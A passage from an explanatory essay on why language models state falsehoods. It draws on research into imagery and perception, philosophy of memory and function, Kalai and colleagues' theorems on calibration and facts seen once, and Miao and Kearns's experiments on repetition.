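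The participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined a striped pattern tilted to the left or right, and rated how vivid it was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a faint real pattern gradually appeared in the noise. Among the 272 people in the analysis, 41% judged the pattern real when it had the tilt they were imagining, compared with 25% when it had the other tilt. When the tilts matched, people who judged the pattern real gave their imagery an average vividness of 3.12, compared with 2.16 among those who thought they had only imagined it.

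If people discounted whatever they knew they were imagining, a matching pattern should have been harder to detect. The results instead fit a model in which the brain adds the two signals together:

total strength = strength of imagery + α × strength of sensory input

The constant α sets how much the sensory input counts. A person judges the pattern real if the total exceeds a threshold. In everyday life, imagery is usually too weak to cross the threshold by itself.

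In another experiment, imagery sometimes did cross the threshold for being judged real. The tenth trial contained only noise, but about 12% of the 339 people in the analysis reported a real pattern. They had rated their imagery as more vivid than the others had. These figures may understate how often people mistake imagery for perception, because Dijkstra and Fleming excluded anyone who reported a pattern with the wrong tilt. In the first experiment, that included anyone who mistook an imagined pattern for a real one while the screen showed a pattern with the opposite tilt.

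Confidence doesn't reveal these mistakes either. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested 102 people, then another 111 with many trials each. Imagining the pattern they were looking for made people more likely to report seeing it, and their confidence shifted along with their answers. When asked afterwards, participants showed some awareness that imagining had affected their judgments in general, but this didn't help them identify individual errors. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments on language models, the probability of an answer likewise didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones based on real associations.

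The brain may still contain information that a person's answer doesn't reveal. In 2004, Scott Slotnick and Schacter reported that some early visual areas were more active when people correctly recognised a shape than when they falsely recognised a similar one, even though people called both familiar. *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025) reports that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, predicted on individual trials whether people would confuse imagery with perception. Another region, the anterior insula, seems to compare this activity with a threshold, according to Scientific American. Researchers haven't yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people judge to be real.

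The brain can't rely on strength alone to tell imagination from reality. *Imagery* (2026) points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them, and that they can often summon or move an image at will, which they can't do with a real object. But control isn't a perfect cue either, because images also come to mind unbidden and people deliberately direct their attention when they look at real things. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea therefore think the brain has to weigh several cues, none of which is always reliable.

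### Whether seeing and hallucinating share a common core

Philosophers have long debated an inference much like the one behind the all-output view. Suppose someone sees an apple, later hallucinates one, and can't tell the two experiences apart. Many philosophers conclude that both experiences are of the same kind, and that the only difference is whether an apple caused them. They can also argue that if a surgeon reproduced exactly the brain activity involved in seeing the apple, the patient would presumably have the same experience with no apple in the room.

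The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) calls this the common kind claim, which disjunctivists reject. Their name comes from J. M. Hinton's analysis of reports such as "I seem to see a flash of light". Hinton took this to mean "Either I see a flash of light or I'm having that illusion", and argued that it needn't describe a further experience common to both cases. A person can fail to notice a difference between two things without detecting anything they share.

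Later disjunctivists add accounts of what makes seeing special:

- John McDowell is mainly concerned with knowledge. When someone sees an apple, the fact that an apple is there is open to view, which gives them better grounds for believing in it than a hallucination would. They have those grounds even if they couldn't tell from the inside that they weren't hallucinating.
- M. G. F. Martin is mainly concerned with the experience itself. Martin argues that the apple a person sees is a part of their experience. A hallucination has no apple to include, so it must be a fundamentally different kind of event.

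Critics reply that neither Hinton's analysis nor McDowell's point about knowledge rules out a common element in seeing and hallucination. Paul Snowdon observes that "either 2 or an odd prime number" means the same as "a prime number", so an "either–or" description can still pick out a single kind of thing. Someone can also accept that seeing provides knowledge while hallucination doesn't, but explain the difference by conditions outside the experience. Disjunctivists can accept that the surgeon's patient has something in common with a person who sees an apple. Many deny only that this common element is the whole nature of seeing.

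The all-output view resembles the common kind claim, since "Mirela Tosk's birthday is 14 March" is as fluent and definite as the sentence about Paris. The disjunctivist's warning applies here too, because a reader's inability to tell how the model produced two sentences doesn't show that it produced them in the same way. With a model, researchers can check how the sentences were produced, and the probabilities behind these two differ greatly.

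However, accepting a common core wouldn't support the all-output view's use of "hallucination". Philosophers who think that seeing an apple and hallucinating one involve the same kind of experience still call the experience a hallucination only when the person isn't seeing an apple. Similarly, under the failure view, only outputs that don't meet the standard are hallucinations. The failure view is therefore compatible with either side of the debate about perception.

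### Whether remembering and confabulating are one process

Philosophers of memory disagree about confabulation, in which a person sincerely reports a memory that the brain has made up. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the causal theory of memory in *Remembering* (1966). In one of their examples, a man sees a car accident and later forgets it completely after a blow to the head. A stage hypnotist who knows nothing about him then makes a whole audience believe they were in an accident, and by coincidence the suggested details match the one he saw. His new "memory" is accurate, but he isn't remembering the accident, because the memory came from the hypnotist's suggestion and not from what he saw.

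Martin and Deutscher conclude that remembering requires a causal link. The original experience must leave a memory trace, a lasting state in the person, and the trace must help produce the later memory. The man's experience of the accident left no trace that contributed to what he now describes.

The philosopher Sarah Robins combines this requirement with the evidence that memory is constructive. According to *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016), she holds that successful remembering requires both information retained from the event and an accurate reconstruction. The table shows how these conditions apply to several cases.

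| Case | Information retained from the event? | Accurate? | Robins's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly recalling "bed" from a word list | yes | yes | remembering |
| Recalling "sleep" from the same list | yes | no | misremembering |
| "Remembering" a childhood event that an experimenter made up | no | no | confabulation |
| Repeating from a diary something one has forgotten | no | yes | relearning |
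| The hypnotist's accidental match | no | yes | relearning |

Michaelian objects to the last row because Robins's two conditions can't separate relearning from being right by luck. The diary reader and the man at the hypnotist's show both have accurate accounts without retained information, but the diary reader relies on a record of the event, while the man is right by luck. Michaelian calls a case like the man's "veridical confabulation", by analogy with veridical hallucination, in which someone hallucinates a thing that happens to be there.

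Michaelian instead defends the simulation theory, which treats remembering as imagining one's own past. People use the same constructive system to imagine future events, from which they can't have retained any information. So the system can also construct a past event without information from that event, though it may use such information when available. On this theory, a person remembers when a reliable process, one that tends to produce accurate results, produces an accurate result, and misremembers when it produces an inaccurate one. A person confabulates when the process is unreliable, even if the result is accurate. Relearning differs from remembering because the information comes from outside the person.

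Robins argues that simulation theories can't explain why memory errors stay so close to what happened. Without information from the event, nothing would limit which details a person was likely to add. Simulation theorists can answer that a reliable memory system often uses such information, but they deny that remembering requires it.

The causal theory also faces an objection from the science of memory, which is that several experiences can shape a single memory trace. If ten family dinners have all shaped one trace, it is hard to say which dinner a memory based on it comes from. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* defends the theory against this objection.

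Michaelian's theory is the closest human counterpart to the all-output view because it attributes both memories and confabulations to one constructive system. It avoids implying that all remembering is confabulation, but only by describing the process fairly narrowly, so that recalling this morning's breakfast, for example, is distinct from accepting a hypnotist's suggestion. If everything the system does counted as a single process with one overall error rate, accurate memories and lucky confabulations would be equally reliable.

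The same applies to a language model, whose answers about well-known capitals and obscure birthdays need separate treatment. If a model happened to give Mirela Tosk's real birthday, the causal theorist would say that it had no trace of the fact, and the simulation theorist would say that its method was unreliable. Both would liken that answer to a veridical confabulation, but not the answer "Paris".

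### Comparisons with language models

Hintsanen argues that a language model's error lies in presenting unsupported content as supported, and points out that people also generate content before the evidence has settled what is true. In Hintsanen's view, though, language models have no counterpart to the human process of judging whether a signal comes from inside or outside.

Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, emphasises that human hallucinations involve perception and experience, while those of models correspond to no known mental state. This is a good reason to treat "hallucination" as a metaphor when applied to models, but it leaves open how closely their construction of text resembles human construction of perceptions and memories. The two can be compared on correction by sensory input, source monitoring and the causal link to the facts.

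Pretraining is somewhat like predictive processing, because both use prediction errors to improve later predictions. But pretraining compares predictions with what people wrote, not directly with the world, and the correction stops when training ends. If the finished model wrongly writes "14 March", it gets no outside signal of the mistake, whereas the person in the fog can be corrected by light from the gate.

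A model that answers from its weights is therefore more like someone remembering than someone seeing. A person recalling a childhood holiday also can't check the memory against the holiday itself. "Controlled hallucination" better describes an assistant with a search tool, because the pages it finds can contradict what it would otherwise have written.

Hintsanen draws too strong a contrast on source monitoring, because some assistants have the features for familiar and unfamiliar names described earlier. Those features respond to the name, whereas people judge the source of a particular memory from the memory itself, including its sensory detail and setting. But people rely on indirect signs too, and the experiments with striped patterns show that they can mistake a strong enough mental image for something they saw.

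The answer "Paris" is causally linked to the facts through the training text. It still wouldn't count as a memory on Martin and Deutscher's account, because the model never experienced an event that left a trace. But most people also learned about foreign capitals from books and teachers, so it is fairer to compare the model's answer with people's general knowledge than with their memories of their own lives.

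The objection about traces that combine many experiences applies even more strongly to a model's weights. Many pages contributed to the answer "Paris", and the weights that store it also store other facts. It may be impossible to identify the trace of any one page, but the answer still depends on the pages as a whole.

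## Whether a text generator can malfunction

Whether a language model malfunctions when it writes a falsehood depends on whether producing true statements is part of its function. Failing to pump blood is a malfunction in a heart but not in a kidney, because pumping blood isn't a kidney's function. Philosophers have three main accounts of where functions come from, and the accounts give different answers for a base model, an assistant and a product with web search.

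### Three accounts of function

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping seems to be a function. The selected-effects account, best known from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's defense of it, explains the difference by history. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, while the noise made no difference. A diseased heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one, so its function is still to pump blood, even when it can't. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) quotes Millikan as saying of categories based on function that "their members can always be defective".

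On the causal-role account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of a larger system, regardless of the part's history. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining how blood circulates, but to make a noise if we are explaining how doctors diagnose patients with a stethoscope. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, these two accounts have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s. But the causal-role account has trouble with malfunction. A heart that stops pumping no longer contributes to circulation, so the account seems to imply that its role has changed, not that it is failing at its old one.

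Tools are easier to explain by what people want from them. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they clear water and the manufacturer put them there to do so. This explanation is also historical, but the history is short. The first wiper had no predecessors, yet it could still have failed at its job. The third account therefore takes a thing's function directly from the intentions of its designers, and sometimes of its users.

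### What training selects for

Unlike hearts, language models don't have ancestors, but some versions of the selected-effects account also count learning as a form of selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a version by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a behaviour's function is to produce the result that led feedback to reinforce it. A frog will snap at any small black thing that flies past. The habit survived because those things were usually flies, so a frog that catches something else has failed, even though its tongue worked as usual.

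Goldstein and Levinstein point out that mutations in nature are random, whereas training moves a model's weights directly towards a lower loss. They argue that this difference doesn't matter, because evolution and training both favour some results over others and so give us a sense of what counts as success.

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the real next token. *Can structural correspondences* illustrates this by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people have heard the news and nobody retrains the model, so most people and the model still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model's answer about Poland is wrong, but it has predicted the text correctly, which is all that pretraining rewarded. By the same standard, a true completion can be a failure. If a quiz transcript records a contestant naming the wrong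 capital, a base model does better by predicting that wrong answer.

The birthday the model invented for Mirela Tosk is an even clearer case. Pretraining scores only the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, not the sentences it samples. By that standard, spreading probability almost evenly over the possible dates is a success, no matter how often the sampled date is false.

A part of a base model may still have a function that the whole lacks. *Can structural correspondences* describes a possible model that imitates someone who is bad at geography by first working out the real capital and then giving a different answer. The first step would have the function of getting the capital right, because doing so helped the model predict many other texts. If that step produced the wrong city, part of the model would have failed to represent the world correctly.

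Nobody has established whether real models work this way. In one experiment the paper discusses, Chen and colleagues altered two models' internal numbers for a city so that the numbers matched its real latitude and longitude less well. The models then got worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers didn't compare this with altering the numbers that reflect which words occur together, so the models might have been relying mainly on those.

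Functions also matter for what a model's internal states are about, if they are about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, the content of a mental state depends at least partly on function. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken. Some neurons in the visual system, however, have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

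The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this idea to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that a model can be linked to the world through other people's words, as most people are linked to enriched uranium. They attribute the function mainly to post-training. An assistant's immediate function is to predict the next token, but it also has ultimate functions, which are what it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens. When people rank responses for truthfulness and training follows their rankings, the assistant acquires "the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements". A false answer then fails at that function and misrepresents the world. In a later post about the paper, they add more tentatively that text prediction might be enough by itself in closed domains such as board games.

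The strength of this argument depends on how the raters judged answers. If they checked the facts, the truth of an answer explains why they approved of it, and truth is part of the assistant's function. If they judged by tone, the assistant's function is to sound right, and "14 March" fully serves that function. Automatic checks on sums and code don't depend on tone, so an assistant's function could be more strongly tied to truth in arithmetic than in answers about birthdays.

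*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) applies Millikan's theory to the words instead of to the model's internal states. In Reynolds's summary of this use of Millikan, a linguistic device serves a function between speakers and hearers, and that function explains why people keep using it. People presumably keep using sentences of the form "Her birthday is…" because hearers can usually rely on them. If so, "Mirela Tosk's birthday is 14 March" can fail as a statement even when the base model that produced it succeeded as a predictor.

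### What designers and users want

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an article on nonsite.org, treats a model's designers as the source of a truth-linked function. It rejects Steffen Koch's view that a model inherits the reference of names from its training text, on the grounds that training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. Someone could likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books while ignoring their meaning.

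The article still holds that a model's sentences are true or false. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but people designed it to state truths, and it does so when it works as intended. The article borrows Millikan's term "proper function" and concludes that a language model "is designed to yield true sentences relevant to particular queries". An exact duplicate that came into existence by accident, which the article calls a "swamp-LLM", would not state truths, because nobody designed it.

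If this is right, an assistant that gets a birthday wrong has failed in much the same way as a thermostat that shows the wrong temperature. But the comparison overlooks the thermostat's sensor, which lets it measure the temperature. A coin-tossing machine built to predict the weather can't do the job at all, so its wrong predictions aren't breakdowns. The article partly allows for this by saying that design intentions matter when they succeed in producing a competent system. They have succeeded for capital cities, but nothing in the design could produce the right birthday for someone the training text never mentions.

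Designers also want several things from chatbots, including the ability to write fiction and a pleasant manner. Hicks and colleagues take the aim to be convincing text. But OpenAI measures how often its models answer short factual questions correctly and publishes the results, which suggests that it wants them to be accurate as well as to sound human.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that a system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. It calls these "deployment functions" and proposes them as a replacement for functions based on a system's history. On this account, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only next-token prediction.

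One objection is that engineers don't know what most parts of a neural network do, so they can't intend those parts to do anything. The abstract replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates helped it do so. In the same way, a part of a network gets its function from what it contributes to the job people give the whole system. A part that doesn't make its contribution is malfunctioning rather than just playing a different causal role. The abstract also argues that this account of function suits researchers who study the insides of models, since they usually want to know why a model fails at its present job rather than what its training once rewarded.

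On this account, the same weights can fail when a clinic uses them to answer patients' questions and succeed when a novelist uses them to write dialogue. That fits Karpathy's different standards for the bare model and the assistant. But if any use is enough to create a function, a chatbot can malfunction just by failing to give someone next week's lottery numbers. Floridi and colleagues sensibly count only uses that the designer intended or that common usage sanctions, so a telephone that won't hold a door open isn't malfunctioning. Asking an assistant a factual question easily passes this test, but typing the start of a sentence into a base model and expecting the truth probably doesn't.

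The table sets out what each account implies for the three kinds of system.

| Source of the function | Base model | Assistant | Product with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training kept | giving the real next token a high probability | giving responses that score well, including correct ones where the scoring checks facts | the same, plus useful searches if training included searching |
| Role in a larger system | supplying probabilities to the sampling step | composing replies for a chat program | writing search queries and turning pages into answers |
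| What people intend | serving as raw material for assistants | answering questions, among other jobs | giving answers that agree with current sources |

The product with web search shows why it matters which part we are judging. Suppose a user asks it for Mirela Tosk's birthday, which is 22 March, and it answers "14 March". If the search tool found a newspaper page with the right date, the network failed to pass it on. If the tool malfunctioned, the network filled the gap with a guess. If the newspaper misprinted the date as 14 March, and the tool found the page and the network reported it accurately, then the answer was false even though every part of the product worked correctly.

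The causal-role account is good at locating faults of this kind, but it doesn't determine which of the product's abilities we should explain. If we want to explain how the product answers questions, the network's role is to report what the pages contain, but if we want to explain how it keeps subscribers, a confident guess may serve just as well. We have to choose between them on other grounds, such as what people built or bought the product to do.

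### A rewarded guess that turns out wrong

Suppose training scored an assistant's wrong answers the same as "I don't know", as in Alexander's comparison with a test. Training would then favour guessing even when a guess had only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Such an assistant might wrongly tell a user that Tosk's birthday is 14 March, because training kept the habit of guessing, which sometimes produces right answers.

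*The Vector Grounding Problem* mentions a similar case in nature, in which prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. Suppose that running away needlessly uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and that ignoring a real predator does as much harm as losing 100 units. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1%. If a certain rustle in the grass means a predator 2% of the time, the animal should run every time it hears that rustle, and it will be wrong 98 times in 100. Its internal alarm has the function of signalling predators, so each false alarm misrepresents the situation. But there is nothing wrong with the alarm, and animals with a less sensitive one would be more likely to get eaten.

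By this reasoning, the assistant worked properly even though it got the birthday wrong. Floridi and colleagues make the same distinction with an anti-aircraft missile, which can be in perfect order and still miss. It is defective only if it couldn't have hit. But they add that a missile built for slow aircraft isn't defective just because it can't catch a modern jet. Similarly, the assistant isn't defective just because it had no information about Tosk and could only have been right by luck. Nobody can reasonably expect a model to know a birthday that its training text never mentions.

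We can reasonably expect something else from an assistant, which is to say that it doesn't know. A missile can't decline to fire, but an assistant can decline to answer. How we classify the guess therefore depends on how training treated abstention:

- If training never rewarded "I don't know", the guess is a normal product of that training, and any fault lies in the scoring.
- If training did reward it for questions about unknown people, the assistant probably has a mechanism whose function is to block such guesses, and the mechanism failed on this occasion. Something like this happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku named a paper that Karpathy didn't write.
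- If raters simply liked definite answers, right or wrong, the guess didn't even miss, because it did exactly what training had kept such answers for.

Even in the Claude case, one failure doesn't prove that the mechanism is defective. A mechanism that blocked every bad guess would also block many good answers, so developers have to accept that some bad guesses will get through and some good answers will be blocked, as with the animal's alarm.

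### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an artefact can malfunction. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from things of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car, but it fails more often than a normal one. An artefact misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Some film cameras took good pictures but got hot enough to burn the user.

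Because a side effect must be avoidable to count as a misfunction, they didn't count a car's exhaust fumes as one in 2014. They expected this to change as cleaner cars became widely available at a similar price.

They argue that software can't dysfunction. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so one copy can't be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault. If a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but writes *x* + *y*, every copy correctly adds the numbers, and the mistake is the programmer's. A program can misfunction only in a loose sense, when it has a side effect that another program for the same job doesn't have. One of their examples is a word processor that restarts whenever the user takes certain steps, while a rival product doesn't. Fresco and Primiero had already argued in *Miscomputation* (2013) that malfunction is only one of several types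 of error in computing.

The argument about copies also applies to language models. All copies of o4-mini have the same weights, so although it got most of the SimpleQA questions wrong, no copy was worse than the rest. Similarly, Floridi and colleagues say a cheap dart gun isn't defective if it hits the target as often as other guns of its type. But they also allow comparison with a broader type, so a line of cameras that never took a picture would be dysfunctional as cameras. Compared with assistants in general, a model that almost never answers "I don't know" can be dysfunctional too, and more so once people are used to assistants that do.

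The rest of their argument fits a trained network less well. They define software as an ordered sequence of instructions that a machine can execute, but a model's weights are numbers, not instructions. The program that reads the weights and does the arithmetic is software in their sense, and it may be free of mistakes.

That program doesn't determine what the network is for, either. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network that a bank trained to produce credit scores. With different training data, the same program could have become a tool for inferring people's political affiliation or favourite films. Floridi and colleagues use the example of a program that computes factorials, whose specification defines the right output for every whole number, but no specification lists the right answer to everything a user might ask an assistant. Developers make design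 errors when they choose training data or rewards, but nobody wrote "14 March" into the model the way the careless programmer wrote the plus sign.

*Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) rejects the argument even for ordinary software. The paper says the argument assumes that a program is a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls the machine. Modern software is too complex for engineers to find every fault, and many people help create and run it, so its performance can suffer without any hardware failure or design error. The objection is even stronger for an assistant, whose answers depend on weights that nobody wrote, the instructions a company adds to the prompt, and whatever pages a search returns.

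The distinction between the two kinds of malfunction is still useful because it shows how the choice of function changes the way falsehoods are classified. Falsehoods are failures at an assistant's job if that job includes answering correctly. If the job is only to write fluently, they are a side effect, and they count as a misfunction to the extent that a comparable assistant avoids them.

### A 30% chance of rain

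If a forecaster gives tomorrow a 30% chance of rain and it rains, that doesn't show that anything went wrong, since it rains on about 30% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance. A jammed instrument would be a malfunction, and it would show up over many forecasts, perhaps as rain on 60 out of 100 such days.

Now suppose that a radio station allows only definite forecasts. Whenever the chance of rain the next day is 30%, the presenter rolls a ten-sided die and announces "It will rain tomorrow" on three of the numbers and "It will be dry" on the other seven. The presenter wrongly announces rain 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7) and wrongly announces dry weather another 21% (0.7 × 0.3), so 42% of the announcements are false. Announcing "dry" every time would reduce that to 30%. The forecaster's probabilities are as accurate as before and the die is fair, but listeners hear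 many false statements and cannot tell how uncertain they are.

An assistant that samples a birthday from a nearly flat distribution combines the roles of the forecaster and the presenter. Nothing may have broken, since the network computed its probabilities and the sampling step picked from them as it should. A base model may not have failed in any other way either, because its whole function was to match the probabilities of text. An assistant that gets a question wrong may also be no more defective than a missile that misses its target.

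A false answer is a failure if training rewarded an assistant for correct answers or if a company offers it to the public for answering questions, because either fact makes answering correctly part of the assistant's purpose.

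## Why training on text produces falsehoods

A base model can do everything that pretraining rewards and still write many false sentences, even if its training text contains none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the fullest explanation. It extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

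The earlier paper uses posts about what people had for lunch to illustrate the problem. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna" on a phone keyboard, but a model that writes such posts by sampling will often describe meals that nobody ate, much as it invents a birthday for Mirela Tosk. Older trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, seldom had this problem because most of their output was gibberish.

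### Using a model to judge statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. They treat the training text as a sample from a larger source that contains no errors. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. They then imagine a test of labelling items as valid or invalid, in which half the items come from the source and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

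Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 relates the model's score on the test to the errors it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the chance that a text the model generates is an error.
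- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that get the wrong label.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the share of the source that those texts make up.

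Suppose the source consists only of statements about the birthdays of 100 people, all equally common. There are 36,500 possible statements, of which 100 are true. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements its correct probability of 0.01. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 0.01 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets about 0.0000274. This is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, or about 0.0000275, so the rule labels every statement about those 20 people invalid, including the true ones.

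The 20 true statements make up 20% of the source and therefore 10% of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The model gives the 80 statements it has learned a total probability of 0.8, which matches their share of the source, so δ is zero. The theorem requires an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about the 20 people a fifth of the time and names the wrong date in 364 cases out of 365.

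The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model produces each error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore produces such errors at least twice as often as the classifier mislabels them.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Their share of the test is also half their share of the source. If δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as the source does. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can account for very little of that total, and most of it must go to errors.

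### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining keeps δ small because correcting the probabilities lowers the loss, which is also why it tends to make base models well calibrated. The correction for δ multiplies the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by one factor and rescales the rest to compensate. Kalai and colleagues show that as this factor starts to move away from 1, the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ. So δ must be zero at a minimum of the loss, provided the network is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment.

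This kind of calibration is easy to achieve. A model that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero, much as a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day can be right on average. So the theorem covers many kinds of model, including ones that don't predict text word by word.

Researchers have mostly measured other kinds of calibration. Kalai and Vempala point out that OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice test, not on statements the model wrote itself. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lost their calibration and became underconfident on mathematics questions when they reasoned before answering. Someone with access to the training text could estimate δ directly by comparing how often training texts and the model's own texts exceed the threshold.

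### Facts seen once

Theorem 1 is only useful if we know how many statements a model is bound to misclassify. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, that number depends on how many of them the training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how many there are.

If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20%. This estimate comes from comparing each recorded bird with the other 99. Only those 20 belong to a species that doesn't appear among the others, so 20% of the birds would have been new to a list of the rest.

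Kalai and colleagues apply this to a simplified world in which each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and the source sometimes gives it and sometimes declines to answer. In Theorem 3, *s* is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*, the number of training examples. *W* is the number of wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%,

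error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then *s* is 0.2, and with 364 wrong dates per person the formula gives

0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A calibrated model would therefore get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. The third term weakens this bound for small datasets. The bound falls to about 8% with a million statements, and with 100,000 it is negative, so any error rate would satisfy it.

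The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the training text never gives. A model can memorise a birthday from a single mention, and the facts seen once only help to estimate how often such people come up. Because the training text reveals nothing about the missing birthdays, the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training. On average, any rule for labelling statements about those people then does no better than a coin toss, which mislabels half of them. The factor of two in Theorem 1 doubles that half to the whole missing share.

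The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the bound is close to the best possible. It describes a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday in its training data and, for everyone else, guesses each date with equal probability. With the same numbers, this model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%. A real network would presumably do worse, because its limited memory would also lose some of the facts in its training data.

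Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. A calibrated model declines to answer about as often as that text does, and people's reasons for writing "I don't know" have nothing to do with what the model has learned.

The theorem behind the 18% figure assumes that people ask about each person as often as the source mentions them, so the figure isn't a forecast for any real chatbot. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails. That seems right if users ask about unusually obscure people, but there should be fewer errors if they ask mostly about celebrities.

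### Capitals, references and letter counts

Country capitals appear many times in any large training text, so almost none are seen only once. With *s* at zero, the bound allows an error rate of zero. It gives no reason to expect errors on capitals, and models rarely make them, though it doesn't prove that a model will get them right. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of the lunch posts might appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

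Invented references to books and articles don't fit this pattern. Authors want people to notice their work, so most publications appear on several web pages, such as a CV, a publisher's site and an index. Few should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet made-up references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Facts seen once can't be the whole explanation, which is consistent with the theorem because it only sets a minimum.

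Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles, less reliable than a database compiled from the same training text. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity, since the weights also have to store many other things. In either case, a program that looks up each reference in such a database could prevent many of these errors without using any information beyond the training text.

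Letter counting is a clearer case of a model poorly suited to its task. In the 2025 preprint of the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, perhaps because it receives the word as four tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

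They also give an example in which more data can't help. A trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It uses only the last two words, "out of", so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. If the two openings are equally common and the model always chooses one of these endings, it will be wrong half the time however much text it trains on. A model that uses the whole sentence can get both right.

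A model may produce falsehoods because it repeats errors in its training text, or because a question requires too much computation to answer, such as how to decrypt a message without the key when the cipher is strong.

### Tests with controlled training text

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests how hallucination relates to calibration and to facts seen once. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers changed how often facts were repeated to vary the share seen once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows this slower rise because miscalibration increased too.

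They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose by counting some training examples twice. In some cases, doing this for about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate, although the share of facts seen once stayed the same.

Miao and Kearns found a similar effect when they trained small transformer models, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on invented biographies. In one experiment with T5-small, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy on particular facts stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept slowly improving it. In two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, but late repetition increased it.

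The repetition probably reduces false statements by making a model write more often about the facts it has seen most, rather than by teaching it more. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence for the theory's account of the causes than for repetition as a remedy.

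### Why the bound doesn't hold for assistants

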